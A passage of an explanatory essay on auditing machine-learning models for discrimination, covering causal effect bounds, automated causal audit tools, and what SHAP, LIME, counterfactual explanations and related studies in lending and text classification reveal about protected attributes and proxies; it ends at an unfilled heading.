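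For each measure, the researchers calculated the largest gap consistent with the data if a given share of cases was affected. In one test, they trained a model on the Adult data to have equal error rates for both groups. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, the true gap in error rates could be the maximum possible.

Selection rates were the most robust measure, as expected, since they don't use the outcome. Comparisons of predictive value, such as whether flagged people in each group are equally likely to reoffend, were the most fragile. These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall where they would do the most damage. An auditor who knows something about the errors can narrow the range of possible results. But a wrong assumption also narrows it, so Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others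 one at a time.

### Reporting bounds

If an effect isn't identified, an auditor can report a range, as with group gaps when race is unrecorded. Without assumptions about hidden factors, an auditor can learn almost nothing about the direct effect from the lender's records. The lender approved 38% of B's applicants. If it had treated them as A, it might have approved none or all of them, so the direct effect could be anywhere from −38 to 62 points.

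Assumptions make the range more useful. Suppose the auditor is confident that no hidden factor changes the chance of approval by more than 30 percentage points, and that none is more than 20 points more common in one group than in the other. If there is only one such factor and it works as debt does in the example, it can contribute at most 6 points in either direction. The direct effect is then between 4 and 16 points, so the auditor can tell that the lender penalises B, but not exactly how much.

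This is harder with more variables. In October 2025, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, published a method that works for any data with a limited number of categories:

1. A discovery algorithm finds the graphs that fit the data, including ones with hidden common causes. The auditor removes any that contradict known facts, such as one in which a criminal record changes a person's age.
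2. The program assumes that people belong to hidden types, which determine how they respond to changes in the other variables. The researchers prove that a limited number of types is enough to represent any hidden factor, however complicated. Four yes-or-no variables with linked hidden causes need 17 types, one for each of the 16 combinations of answers and one more.
3. The program repeatedly draws random versions of the model that fit the data, with different shares of each type and different responses.
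4. It calculates the effect in every version and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

In a test on 50,000 simulated cases, the ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects each contained the true value. That is only one data set, though, so the ranges could have been right by luck.

The reported range differs from a worst-case bound because it leaves out the most extreme 5% of versions, and because how often the program draws each version depends partly on assumptions about hidden types that the data can't correct. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest values drawn to approximate the worst case. The estimate also depends on the graph. When they applied the method to COMPAS, the estimated direct effect of race was exactly zero because the graph they had settled on had no arrow from race to the score.

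### Automated causal audits

Two tools published in 2026 automate much of this work. One is FairMind, a prototype by Berarducci and colleagues. The user gives it a data set, an outcome, a protected attribute, and lists of mediators and confounders. FairMind then calculates the effects with the identification formulas and uses a language model only to write a report on them. When the researchers had the language model analyse 395 student records directly, it got the total effect wrong.

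FairMind assumes that the user's lists are correct and that there are no hidden confounders. These assumptions mattered a lot when the researchers used the tool twice on a revised version of the Adult data to find out why women were more likely than men to have a low income.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | education | relationship status, native country |
| Mediators | working hours | working hours, occupation |
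| Raw gap | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | about 16 points | −0.5 points |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination, and that the gap is mostly due to relationship status. I doubt this conclusion. Being a woman can affect both education and family life, which would make them mediators, not confounders. The original Adult data also list people as "husband" or "wife". If the revised version does too, almost no women are listed as "husband" to compare with the men who are, and the overlap condition fails. FairMind would still produce an estimate, because it adds imaginary cases to every combination and so assumes a 50% chance of low income where it has no data. This might also be why the raw gap changed, since the raw gap shouldn't depend on the graph.

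A user who saw only the written report might not notice any of this. The researchers suggest that future versions could sort mediators from confounders automatically, but discovery algorithms produce conflicting results about which variables are which.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the other tool, which addresses the uncertainty about graphs. It tests common advice for building fair models, such as not removing inputs during training. The tool infers a graph from the data, finds others that fit equally well, and generates new data from each. It then checks whether the advice works for all the graphs.

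In one causal graph of the Adult data, gender influences occupation. In another, occupation influences gender. When the researchers removed inputs from a model trained on data generated from the first graph, the gap between the sexes in true positive rates sometimes grew, by as much as 0.15. With data from the second graph, removing inputs always reduced the gap. Advice that holds in only one of these graphs is not a safe general rule. However, the tool uses discovery algorithms to propose graphs and simple linear equations to generate the data, so even advice that holds in both graphs could fail in practice.

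### Scores and decisions

Auditors must also choose whether to measure effects on the score or on the decision. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company whose managers used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company trains a model on these decisions, using sex as the only input. The model correctly gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

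The margin complement is a person's decision, counted as 1 or 0, minus their score. It is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements, here 2 + 98 = 100 points. An auditor can split each part into direct, indirect and spurious effects. If the model predicts as well as possible and the standard fairness model holds, the effects on the score equal the effects on the past outcome. In this example, the 2 points came from the company's managers, and the company added the other 98 by applying a threshold to the scores.

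Real models usually produce a wide range of scores, so the change is rarely this extreme. It depends on how many people are near the threshold. A threshold can also shrink an effect or hide it completely. Suppose the invented lender uses the approval chances from its original formula as scores, and approves everyone above a threshold:

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
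| Average score | 10 points | 21 points | 31 points |
| Decisions with a threshold of 0.15 | 60 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| Decisions with a threshold of 0.50 | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Decisions with a threshold of 0.85 | 40 points | 30 points | 70 points |

With a threshold of 0.50, the lender approves everyone with a steady record and nobody else. The penalty for belonging to B never changes a decision, so an auditor who looked only at decisions would find no disparate treatment. If the lender later raised the threshold to 0.85 and kept the same model, it would reject every applicant from B and still approve A's applicants with steady records. The auditor could find the 10-point penalty by looking at scores, but couldn't tell from scores alone how much harm it did.

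The threshold complicates the question of business necessity. Even if the lender is allowed to use job records, and its scores reflect a real difference in repayment, a threshold of 0.50 raises the records' contribution to the gap from 21 points to 30. Plecko and Bareinboim's weak business necessity standard would let the lender pass on the 21 points but not add the other nine, while their strong standard would allow all 30.

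The weak standard would be hard to meet, because a loan decision is yes or no and almost any threshold changes the gap. The lender could use each applicant's score as their probability of approval, but it would then refuse some good applicants and accept some worse ones. It could also set a different threshold for each group, but that would probably count as disparate treatment.

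## What do explanation methods show about a protected attribute?

To use an explanation method, an auditor needs to be able to query the finished model but doesn't need its formula or a causal graph. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are local, meaning that each one explains the result for one person, so an auditor has to combine many of them to learn about a group. Partial dependence plots describe the model as a whole.

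### How the methods work

We can try all four on the lender's original formula:

approval = 0.2 + 0.7 × steady job − 0.1 × group B

#### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw one for the group, the auditor sets all 2,000 applicants' group to A, leaves their job records unchanged and averages the model's predictions, then does the same with B. The average is 58.5% with everyone set to A and 48.5% with everyone set to B, so the plot shows the lender's 10-point penalty. For an input such as income, the auditor repeats this at many values and joins the averages into a curve.

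The plot shows only averages, so it would be flat for sex at the hypothetical start-up that penalises young women and older men by 20 points each.

#### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model around one applicant with a simpler formula:

1. The program creates many variants of the applicant by changing inputs at random.
2. It runs the model on every variant.
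3. It gives more weight to variants that resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the model's predictions.

If f is the model, g the simple formula and w(z) the weight on variant z, LIME looks for the g that minimises:

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The coefficients of g are the explanation. The lender's formula is already linear, so LIME would roughly recover its coefficients, −0.1 and 0.7. For a nonlinear model, the coefficients of g can depend heavily on how close a variant has to be to count, which the user chooses.

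#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. It differs from the counterfactuals in causal methods because the auditor changes an input without asking what else about the person would have been different.

Suppose the lender uses its formula as a score and approves everyone who scores above 0.85. An applicant from group B with a steady job record scores 0.80 and doesn't get the loan. Changing the applicant's group to A raises the score to 0.90 and reverses the decision, which is strong evidence of disparate treatment.

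At a threshold of 0.50, only a steady job record can reverse a refusal, so the group appears in no explanation. At 0.15, an applicant from group B without a steady job record could get the loan if either their job record or their group were different. A lender that chooses which explanation to give can then cite the job record and omit the group.

#### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the model's inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

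For any set of inputs S, let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others take values drawn from all applicants. The value for input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain j. The last bracket is the change in the average prediction from adding j to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. The result is the average change from adding j when the applicant's details are filled in one at a time, taken over every possible order.

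Take an applicant from B without a steady job record:

| Details filled in | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| Group B | 48.5% |
| No steady record | 15% |
| Both | 10% |

Adding the group lowers the prediction by 5 points and adding the job record lowers it by 38.5, whichever is added first. The SHAP values are therefore −5 and −38.5 points, which add up to the drop from 53.5% to 10%.

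A model with two inputs requires only four averages, but every further input doubles the number, and Amsterdam's Smart Check, with 15 inputs, would require 32,768. Software therefore usually samples the sets of inputs or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### The lender's gap in SHAP values

An auditor can average each feature's SHAP values within each group and compare the averages, as SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* recommends. Because each applicant's values add up to that applicant's prediction, the differences between the group averages add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions.

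| Average SHAP value | Group variable | Job record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +5 | +10.5 | +15.5 |
| Group B | −5 | −10.5 | −15.5 |
| Difference | 10 | 21 | 31 |

These are the same 10 and 21 points as in the causal decomposition. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) explains why the results match when the model is linear. An input's SHAP value is then its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Averaging these SHAP values within each group leads to the same calculation that the causal method uses for the job record.

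But SHAP doesn't use any information about why the job records differ, so it would give the same 21 points if a confounder such as age explained the difference. An auditor who calls those points an indirect effect assumes there are no confounders.

#### Interactions

The match also depends on the formula being additive. Suppose the lender penalises B's applicants by 20 points only if they lack a steady record. It still approves 90% of A's applicants with a steady record and 20% of those without one, but now approves 90% and 0% of B's. The gap is 33 points.

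| | Group | Job record |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effects for B's applicants | 12 | 21 |
| Difference in average SHAP values | 9 | 24 |

The direct effect is 12 points because 60% of B's applicants lack a steady record and lose 20 points each. Only 30% of A's applicants would lose those points if the lender treated them as B, for an average loss of 6 points. The SHAP figure of 9 is the average over both groups. It is a reasonable summary of the model, but it understates the average loss in B, the only group the lender penalizes.

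#### Correlated inputs

All these figures come from interventional SHAP, which draws the missing details independently of the known ones. If an applicant's group is fixed as B, it still draws job records from all applicants, 55% of whom have a steady record. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws them only from applicants in group B, 40% of whom have a steady record.

For the original lender, conditional SHAP changes the attribution from 10 points for group and 21 for job record to about 20 and 11. When it fills in group first, it attributes the whole 31-point gap to group, because knowing someone's group also helps predict their job record. When it fills in job record first, it attributes only about 9 points to group. Group's share is the average of these two values, about 20 points.

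An auditor testing for disparate treatment should use the interventional version, because the lender deducts 10 points for belonging to B, not 20. However, this version runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so the results can depend partly on how the model scores unrealistic applicants.

### When the model never receives the group

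The blind lender's formula, 0.13 + 0.73 × steady job, leaves a 22-point gap in approvals. Interventional SHAP attributes all 22 points to the job record and none to the group, which isn't an input. LIME, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations also show no effect of the group. All four methods describe the model correctly, but an auditor who checked them only for the protected attribute would miss the whole gap.

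With conditional SHAP, an auditor can add group membership as an extra column even though the model ignores it. Group membership then gets 11 of the 22 points. Mougan and colleagues show that this test is unreliable. In their counterexample, one group has scores of −2 and 2, the other has scores of −1 and 1, and all four scores are equally common. Both groups average zero, so conditional SHAP gives group membership a value of zero for everyone. Yet a lender with a threshold of 1.5 would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.

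The same thing happens with real data. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict income from the Adult census data, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. The SHAP value for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The retrained model relied on marital status and relationship status in place of sex.

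#### Putting the attribute back

SHAP's documentation suggests investigating proxies like these by retraining the model with the protected attribute included. Its example simulates 10,000 borrowers whose true risk of default doesn't depend on sex, then introduces two errors. The records understate women's job histories, which makes women look riskier, and miss some of the women's defaults, which makes women look safer. The errors cancel out, so men and women get similar average scores.

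The SHAP values still show both errors. Job history counts against women, and a shopping score that correlates with sex counts in their favour. When sex is added as an input, the shopping score's contribution shifts entirely to sex, while job history's contribution does not change. This suggests that the model was using the shopping score as a proxy for sex, whereas the job histories contained a separate error.

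If an auditor does this with the blind lender, the contribution of the job record falls from 22 points to 21, and the group gets the 10-point penalty that the old decisions contained. So about one of the blind model's 22 points came from that penalty.

The auditor needs the training data and each applicant's group to do this. The results are also harder to interpret outside a simulation, because the group variable will reflect any real difference in repayment that the other inputs don't capture. SHAP's documentation describes a similar limit. If women's reported incomes are lower than men's, the explanation looks the same whether women earn less or the records are wrong.

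Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call the extra weight on a proxy induced discrimination. They propose training the model with the protected attribute and then averaging out its effect, instead of leaving the attribute out from the start. For the lender, this gives 0.15 + 0.7 × steady job. The job record has its original weight again, and the gap is 21 points.

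### Methods designed to find proxies

Begley and colleagues apply Shapley's formula to the group gap instead of to individual predictions. They divide each prediction by its group's share of the population and reverse the sign for one of the two groups. The average of the resulting numbers is the group gap, and the Shapley values split it among the inputs.

For a gap in approval rates, this procedure gives the same figures as subtracting the groups' average SHAP values, so for the blind lender it again attributes zero to the group and 22 to the job record. Its advantage is that it also works for other measures, such as gaps in error rates. A developer can shift the attribution from one input to another but can't reduce the total without reducing the gap.

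They also adjusted the census model until the gap nearly disappeared. Marital status still contributed to a gap in the adjusted model, but the model's use of sex and relationship status cancelled out that contribution. An auditor could not have detected either effect by measuring only the gap.

#### Comparing reasons for refusal

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) compare counterfactual explanations between groups. For each input, their program tests whether changing it to a default value would reverse the decision. It then identifies inputs that appear more often in the protected group's explanations. In the Adult data, marital status was the input most over-represented in women's explanations.

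*Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a clearer example, using records of young offenders in Catalonia. Of the foreigners predicted to reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if listed as local. The reverse never happened. When the researchers removed foreign status and retrained the model, national group appeared more often in the explanations for foreigners than in those for locals, so the model still had an obvious proxy for foreign status.

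Most tools for counterfactual explanations try to suggest changes that a person could make. Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow changes that a person can't make, because advice such as "change your native language" is very informative to an auditor, even though it is useless to an applicant. Their program also searches all possible explanations, which leaves the model's owner less freedom to pick a harmless one.

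This kind of comparison can miss a gap if the auditor counts explanations only among refused applicants. If the blind lender uses a threshold of 0.50, every refused applicant gets the same explanation, the lack of a steady job record. That explanation applies to 100% of refused applicants in both groups, even though the lender refuses 60% of B and 30% of A. The auditor should report those refusal rates too.

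#### A test of "equal treatment"

Mougan and colleagues look at all the explanations together. They say that a model achieves equal treatment if the SHAP values of its inputs, excluding the protected attribute, are statistically independent of group membership. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict people's group from their explanations. An AUC of 0.5 means the inspector does no better than chance.

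In the blind lender's scores, a steady job record adds 33 points and the lack of one subtracts 40. An inspector that guesses A whenever it sees +33 has an AUC of 0.65, so the lender fails the test and the proxy is detected. But the blind lender treats any two people with the same record identically, so failing is not evidence of disparate treatment, and "equal treatment" is a confusing name for what the test measures.

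The test is stricter than comparing approval rates. Suppose a lender gives 20 points for a steady job and 20 for savings. If applicants in group A more often have steady jobs and those in group B more often have savings, the two groups can have the same scores overall and still fail the test, because they earned their points in different ways. Mougan and colleagues regard this as unequal treatment, though many people would see nothing wrong with it.

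Testing explanations can avoid false alarms that arise from testing the inputs directly. In simulated data, one input was related to group membership but was no use for predicting the outcome. Inspectors that used the inputs raised a false alarm, but the inspector that used only the explanations did not. On US census data, education was among the inputs that contributed most to differences between racial groups in the model's income predictions, while hours worked contributed less.

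#### Conflicting answers about marital status

The methods don't always agree about which input is responsible for a group gap, or even about which group an input harms. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, also divide the gap among the inputs, and add a test of whether each contribution is statistically significant. They tried five ways of dividing it on the census data that Begley and Goethals used. Under most of the five, age and working hours appeared to penalise women, while marital status appeared to penalise men.

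Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major contributor to the gap between men and women, and Goethals and colleagues had found that it was unusually common in women's explanations. The studies used different models and different ways of removing an input, which may explain the conflict. An auditor who ran only one of these methods would not have seen the conflict.

### How much can an auditor learn from explanations?

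An auditor who can query a model can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in the protected attribute and check whether the decisions differ. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, about 300 random pairs give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out whether the auditor needs fewer queries if the model's owner supplies an explanation with each decision.

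| Explanation | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None, random pairs | Any | More, the rarer the differing pairs |
| Closest counterfactual | Linear | 1 |
| Anchor | Linear | About as many as learning the model without explanations |
| Path through the tree | Decision tree | In proportion to the number of branching points and endpoints |

One counterfactual is enough for a linear model. With two inputs, such as income and age, the model separates approvals from refusals with a straight line, and the shortest route from any applicant to that line meets it at a right angle. That route changes age only if the model gives age some weight.

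An anchor is a rule such as "income above $50,000 and no missed payments" that covers the applicant and other people who mostly get the same decision. It may do little to help an audit, because the people it covers can all be far from the decision boundary. But Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors reduced the number of queries in experiments, and that auditing a decision tree usually took far fewer queries than the worst case.

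The single-query result relies on treating every input as a continuous number. For an applicant from B without a steady job record, the closest counterfactual at a threshold of 0.50 is to have 56% of a steady job record and be 8% less a member of B. That explanation would reveal the penalty, but no lender would send it to an applicant. A realistic explanation would mention only the job record. The theory also assumes that the owner answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the model's type. Since the query tests whether the model uses a given input, the auditor can't use it to find a proxy they don't think to test.

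#### When explanations carry no information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider an auditor who knows what type of model a lender uses and sees one decision. Many models of that type would have made the same decision. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the lender's model could treat a random sample of other people.

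They proved that the common methods often fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complicated:

- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and informative if the auditor knows a limit on the depth.
- Counterfactual explanations are uninformative for such trees unless they are guaranteed to be the closest ones, which the search methods used in practice don't guarantee.
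- Gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the inputs and of which LIME computes a variant, are informative only if the model's response can't change too abruptly.

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average prediction and on predictions for people who share at least one exact input value with the applicant. If the inputs are continuous, like income to the cent, a random sample almost certainly contains no such people. A deep enough tree can therefore give everyone in the sample any score and still produce the same SHAP values for the applicant.

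Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so an auditor with SHAP values for 2,000 applicants still can't be certain how an arbitrarily complicated model would treat the next applicant.

This is less damaging to audits than it sounds. The SHAP values for those 2,000 applicants still add up to the gap between the groups they came from. The definition also requires certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely without ruling them out. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

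The results also don't apply to the invented lender, whose model has only two yes-or-no inputs. An auditor could learn everything about that model from four queries, without any explanations. For a complicated model, the auditor should ask the owner for explanations and a guarantee about the model's structure, such as a maximum tree depth. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are reliable for every applicant only when the model is fairly simple, which is close to Rudin's argument for using an interpretable model in the first place.

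## Do explanations reveal discrimination when they are tested?

Researchers can check an explanation of the invented lender's model against its formula, but they have no known correct explanation to compare against for a credit model with hundreds of inputs. They have instead tested explanations by changing the data to see whether a gap shrinks, swapping words in a text to see whether the prediction changes, and showing explanations to people to see what they notice. So far, explanations have been more useful for finding bias than for choosing or repairing a model.

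### Seven companies' tools and four credit models

The most detailed test in lending comes from FinRegLab, a US research non-profit, and Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built four models that predict default from credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. A logistic regression and a simple neural network used few inputs, while a larger neural network and boosted trees built with XGBoost used hundreds. None of the models used race as an input. The records didn't include it, so the researchers inferred which applicants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

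Six of the seven participating companies used their own tools to pick the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between minority and other applicants. The researchers did the same with open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which scrambles one input and measures how much worse the model predicts. (The companies sell such tools, and JPMorgan Chase was among the study's funders.)

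In the first test, the researchers resampled the non-minority applicants until both groups had the same distribution of a chosen input, then recalculated the impact ratio. For the invented lender, resampling on job record would lower group A's approval rate from 69% to 48%, as in the earlier weighting example, and raise the impact ratio from 0.55 to 0.79. For comparison, they repeated the test with randomly chosen inputs.

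In the second test, they changed all ten inputs in the direction that should help minority applicants and left everything else unchanged. They then recalculated the standardised mean difference between the groups' scores, which had been about 0.57 before the changes.

| Model | Rise in impact ratio, tools' top three inputs | Rise in impact ratio, three random inputs | Standardised difference after changing ten inputs |
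|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simple neural network | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Large neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The first test looks encouraging, especially for the large models, where the tools' choices did about twice as well as random ones. But resampling changes more than the chosen input. If an auditor equalises the number of bankruptcies, the groups also become more alike in missed payments and other things associated with bankruptcy. The second test changes only the ten inputs, and it removes little of the difference for the large models. For XGBoost, the average impact ratio worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. One reason may be that, in a complex model, the same change in an input can help some applicants and hurt others.

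Each of the ten inputs is therefore best read as a label for a cluster of related facts. For example, "bankruptcies drive the gap" may reasonably describe how the two groups' credit histories differ, but poorly predict what would happen if only the number of bankruptcies changed.

The choice of tool also mattered. When the researchers equalised one input at a time, tools based on SHAP beat the random benchmark in 98% of cases, and those based on LIME or permutation importance did so in 88%. Three other tools, which did not measure how much the model relied on each input, beat it in only 19%. One of them looked for the inputs that best predicted minority status, but such inputs contribute little to the gap if the model hardly uses them. The other two used variants of the drop-one analysis common among lenders.

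### Why finding the inputs didn't fix the model

The companies then had to suggest fairer models that predicted default about as well. Five took part, and the researchers added a method of their own. Two companies recommended dropping the inputs most responsible for the gap and retraining. One recommended reweighting the training data, which changed almost nothing. The other three methods automated the search:

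- The researchers' method trained the model to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the gap between groups.
- A company combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that tries to guess each applicant's group.
- Another company tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, leaving someone else to compare the resulting models for fairness.

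For XGBoost, the better of the two dropping strategies narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. The automated searches typically raised the impact ratio by about 0.10 and lowered AUC by about 2.5 percentage points.

If a lender used the original XGBoost models and approved everyone with a predicted default risk below 20%, it would approve about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. With the fairest model from each automated search, the approval rate would be 10, 11 and 20 percentage points higher for minority applicants, and between 0 and 8 points higher for others. But the false approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 7, 8 and 16 points, so some of the new borrowers would default.

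The invented lender can show why dropping an input is a poor repair. Its blind model uses only the job record and has a 22-point gap. Suppose the lender also knows who receives regular salary deposits, and that this matches the job record for 90% of people, whatever their group or the lender's decision. If the lender drops the job record and refits the model to the same decisions using deposits, the formula becomes:

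approval = 0.22 + 0.58 × regular deposits

Regular deposits are 24 points more common in group A, so a gap of 14 points remains, about a third less than before. Meanwhile, the number of past decisions that the input predicts wrongly rises by about half, from 270 to 416 out of 2,000. With hundreds of inputs, a model can combine many such stand-ins and restore still more of the gap. An automated search can adjust all the inputs together, which is probably why it did better.

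These improvements also held up on new applicants. The researchers created a second data set with more applicants from areas with many households of colour, which raised the minority share from 20% to 28%. Every model predicted less well on this data and had larger gaps, but the alternatives were still clearly fairer than the originals. When the companies searched again on this data without being told which applicants belonged to a minority, achieving the same fairness lowered AUC by only another 1 or 2 points.

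The study doesn't show that dropping inputs always fails. Only two companies recommended it for the researchers' models, and it sometimes helped with the logistic regression, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped inputs with others. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so a lender's own staff, who know what every input means, might choose better ones to drop. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, so their gaps were larger than usual.

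#### A correct diagnosis can still leave the remedy open

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that research on explanations rarely distinguishes bias that a system creates from inequality that it accurately reflects. They discuss a model that the Austrian public employment service designed to predict whether job seekers would find work. The service planned to support people with a medium chance, between 25% and 66%. Being a woman, having care responsibilities or being a citizen of a non-European country lowered the predicted chance.

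An explanation of this model would correctly show that being a woman counted against an applicant, but it would not show whether employers really were less likely to hire women or the data misrepresented women's prospects. Developers could correct inaccurate data, but Fahimi and colleagues argue that if the data were accurate, the problem calls for social and political action instead of a technical fix.

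The division is a little too simple, because an organisation also chooses how to use an accurate prediction. The employment service could have kept the same scores and offered more help to people who scored low.

### Text classifiers

Text allows a more direct test because researchers can change a word and run the model again. Explanations of text models are also easy to read, since most methods highlight the words that influenced the prediction.

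#### Biographies and court cases

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether making a model fairer also improves its explanations, and whether improving its explanations makes it fairer. They trained some models to recognise five medical occupations using 10,000 short biographies, and others to predict which human right a state had violated using 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Some versions used one of five methods for reducing bias. Others used one of three methods that force a model to base its prediction on a short extract of the text, which then serves as the explanation.

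The researchers measured fairness by comparing F1 scores between men and women, and between cases against Eastern European states and cases against other states. An F1 score combines how many examples of each type a model finds with how often its labels are right. The researchers judged each explanation by how many of the words or paragraphs in a reference set it also picked out. For the biographies, the reference set was the words people had marked as relevant.

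Without any special method, the biography model had a 2.0-point gap between men and women, and its explanations recovered 52% of the words that people had marked. Only one of the five bias-reduction methods clearly narrowed the gap, to 1.0 point, and all five made the explanations match people's choices less closely. In the court cases, the extract methods improved the match from 49% to as much as 57%, but the gap between states grew from 0.2 points to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

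Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. Many of these differences are small, and people had marked only 100 of the biographies, so the study can't rule out a weak relationship. But their results are a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking explanation as evidence of fairness. An explanation can highlight "surgery" and "hospital", the words a person would choose, even if the model identifies male surgeons more reliably than female ones.

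Explanations did expose an extreme case. The researchers made a training set in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The resulting model recognised none of the male nurses in the test data. Its explanations showed that it counted "she" and "her" towards nursing and "he" against it. When the researchers replaced names, titles and pronouns with neutral ones, the F1 score for male nurses rose from zero to 61.5.

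With the ordinary biographies, however, the same replacement widened the gap from 2.0 to 4.2 points, even though it removed information about gender. A second model that guessed gender from the first model's internal representation of a biography was right 65% of the time instead of 93%. An auditor who looked for gendered words in the explanations would probably have preferred the model with the larger gap.

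#### Three uses of explanations in hate speech detection

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested separately whether explanations can be used to find biased predictions, choose the fairest model and train a fairer one. They used five language models that label online comments as toxic or not, 16 variants of explanation methods, and two collections of comments that mention race, gender or religion.

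For each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and measured how far the prediction moved:

unfairness = | probability for the original − average probability for the swapped versions |

Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% chance of being toxic, but gives the same comment a 50% chance when it is about Christians and a 60% chance when it is about Jews. The swapped versions average 55%, so the unfairness is 15 points. The researchers then checked whether explanations gave the words naming the group more importance in comments where unfairness was high.

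The best explanation methods were good at finding biased predictions. In one test, the researchers took 4,000 predictions about comments mentioning race and flagged the half in which a gradient-based explanation gave the most importance to the words naming a racial group. Swapping the group named in the comment for another changed the flagged predictions by 5.0 points on average and the others by 0.09.

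Asking a language model to identify biased predictions was much less reliable. When the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions, it flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and those were less biased on average than the ones it didn't flag. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, with an average change of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the rest. Both models are small by late-2026 standards, so current models might do better.

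The explanations succeeded partly because of how the test was designed. One of the most successful methods, occlusion, deletes a word and measures how the prediction changes, which is close to swapping the word. An auditor who can query the model and has a list of group words could make the swaps directly. The researchers also measured importance only for words on such a list, so their result doesn't show that explanations can find proxies, such as a dialect associated with one group.

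The explanations failed as a way to choose a fair model. The researchers ranked versions of a model by how much importance their explanations gave to group words in a few hundred comments, then compared this ranking with the models' unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring unfairness on the first set of comments by swapping words. For the language models that worked from prompts, the simpler approach ranked every version correctly.

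Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model distributes importance among words. A score of 0.3 may therefore mean different things in two versions of the same model, even if it can help compare two comments within one version. The explanations also often took more computing time than the direct measurement. Neither approach could predict which model would have the smallest gap in error rates between groups, perhaps because a few hundred comments contain too few errors.

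**Training a fairer model.** The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + α × importance of group words

A larger α makes the model rely less on those words. Raising α consistently narrowed gaps between groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier study had found that such penalties could make models less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they chose α. They tried several values and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and measured fairness, whereas the earlier researchers had considered only accuracy.

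As in the lending study, a repair worked when developers added a fairness-related target to training and then measured the gap. But after training with the penalty, explanations based on a model's attention weights, which show how strongly it connects words, became much worse at revealing the remaining bias. Occlusion and some gradient-based methods still worked, so an auditor should avoid checking a model with the same kind of explanation that its developers used to train it.

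### When explanation methods disagree

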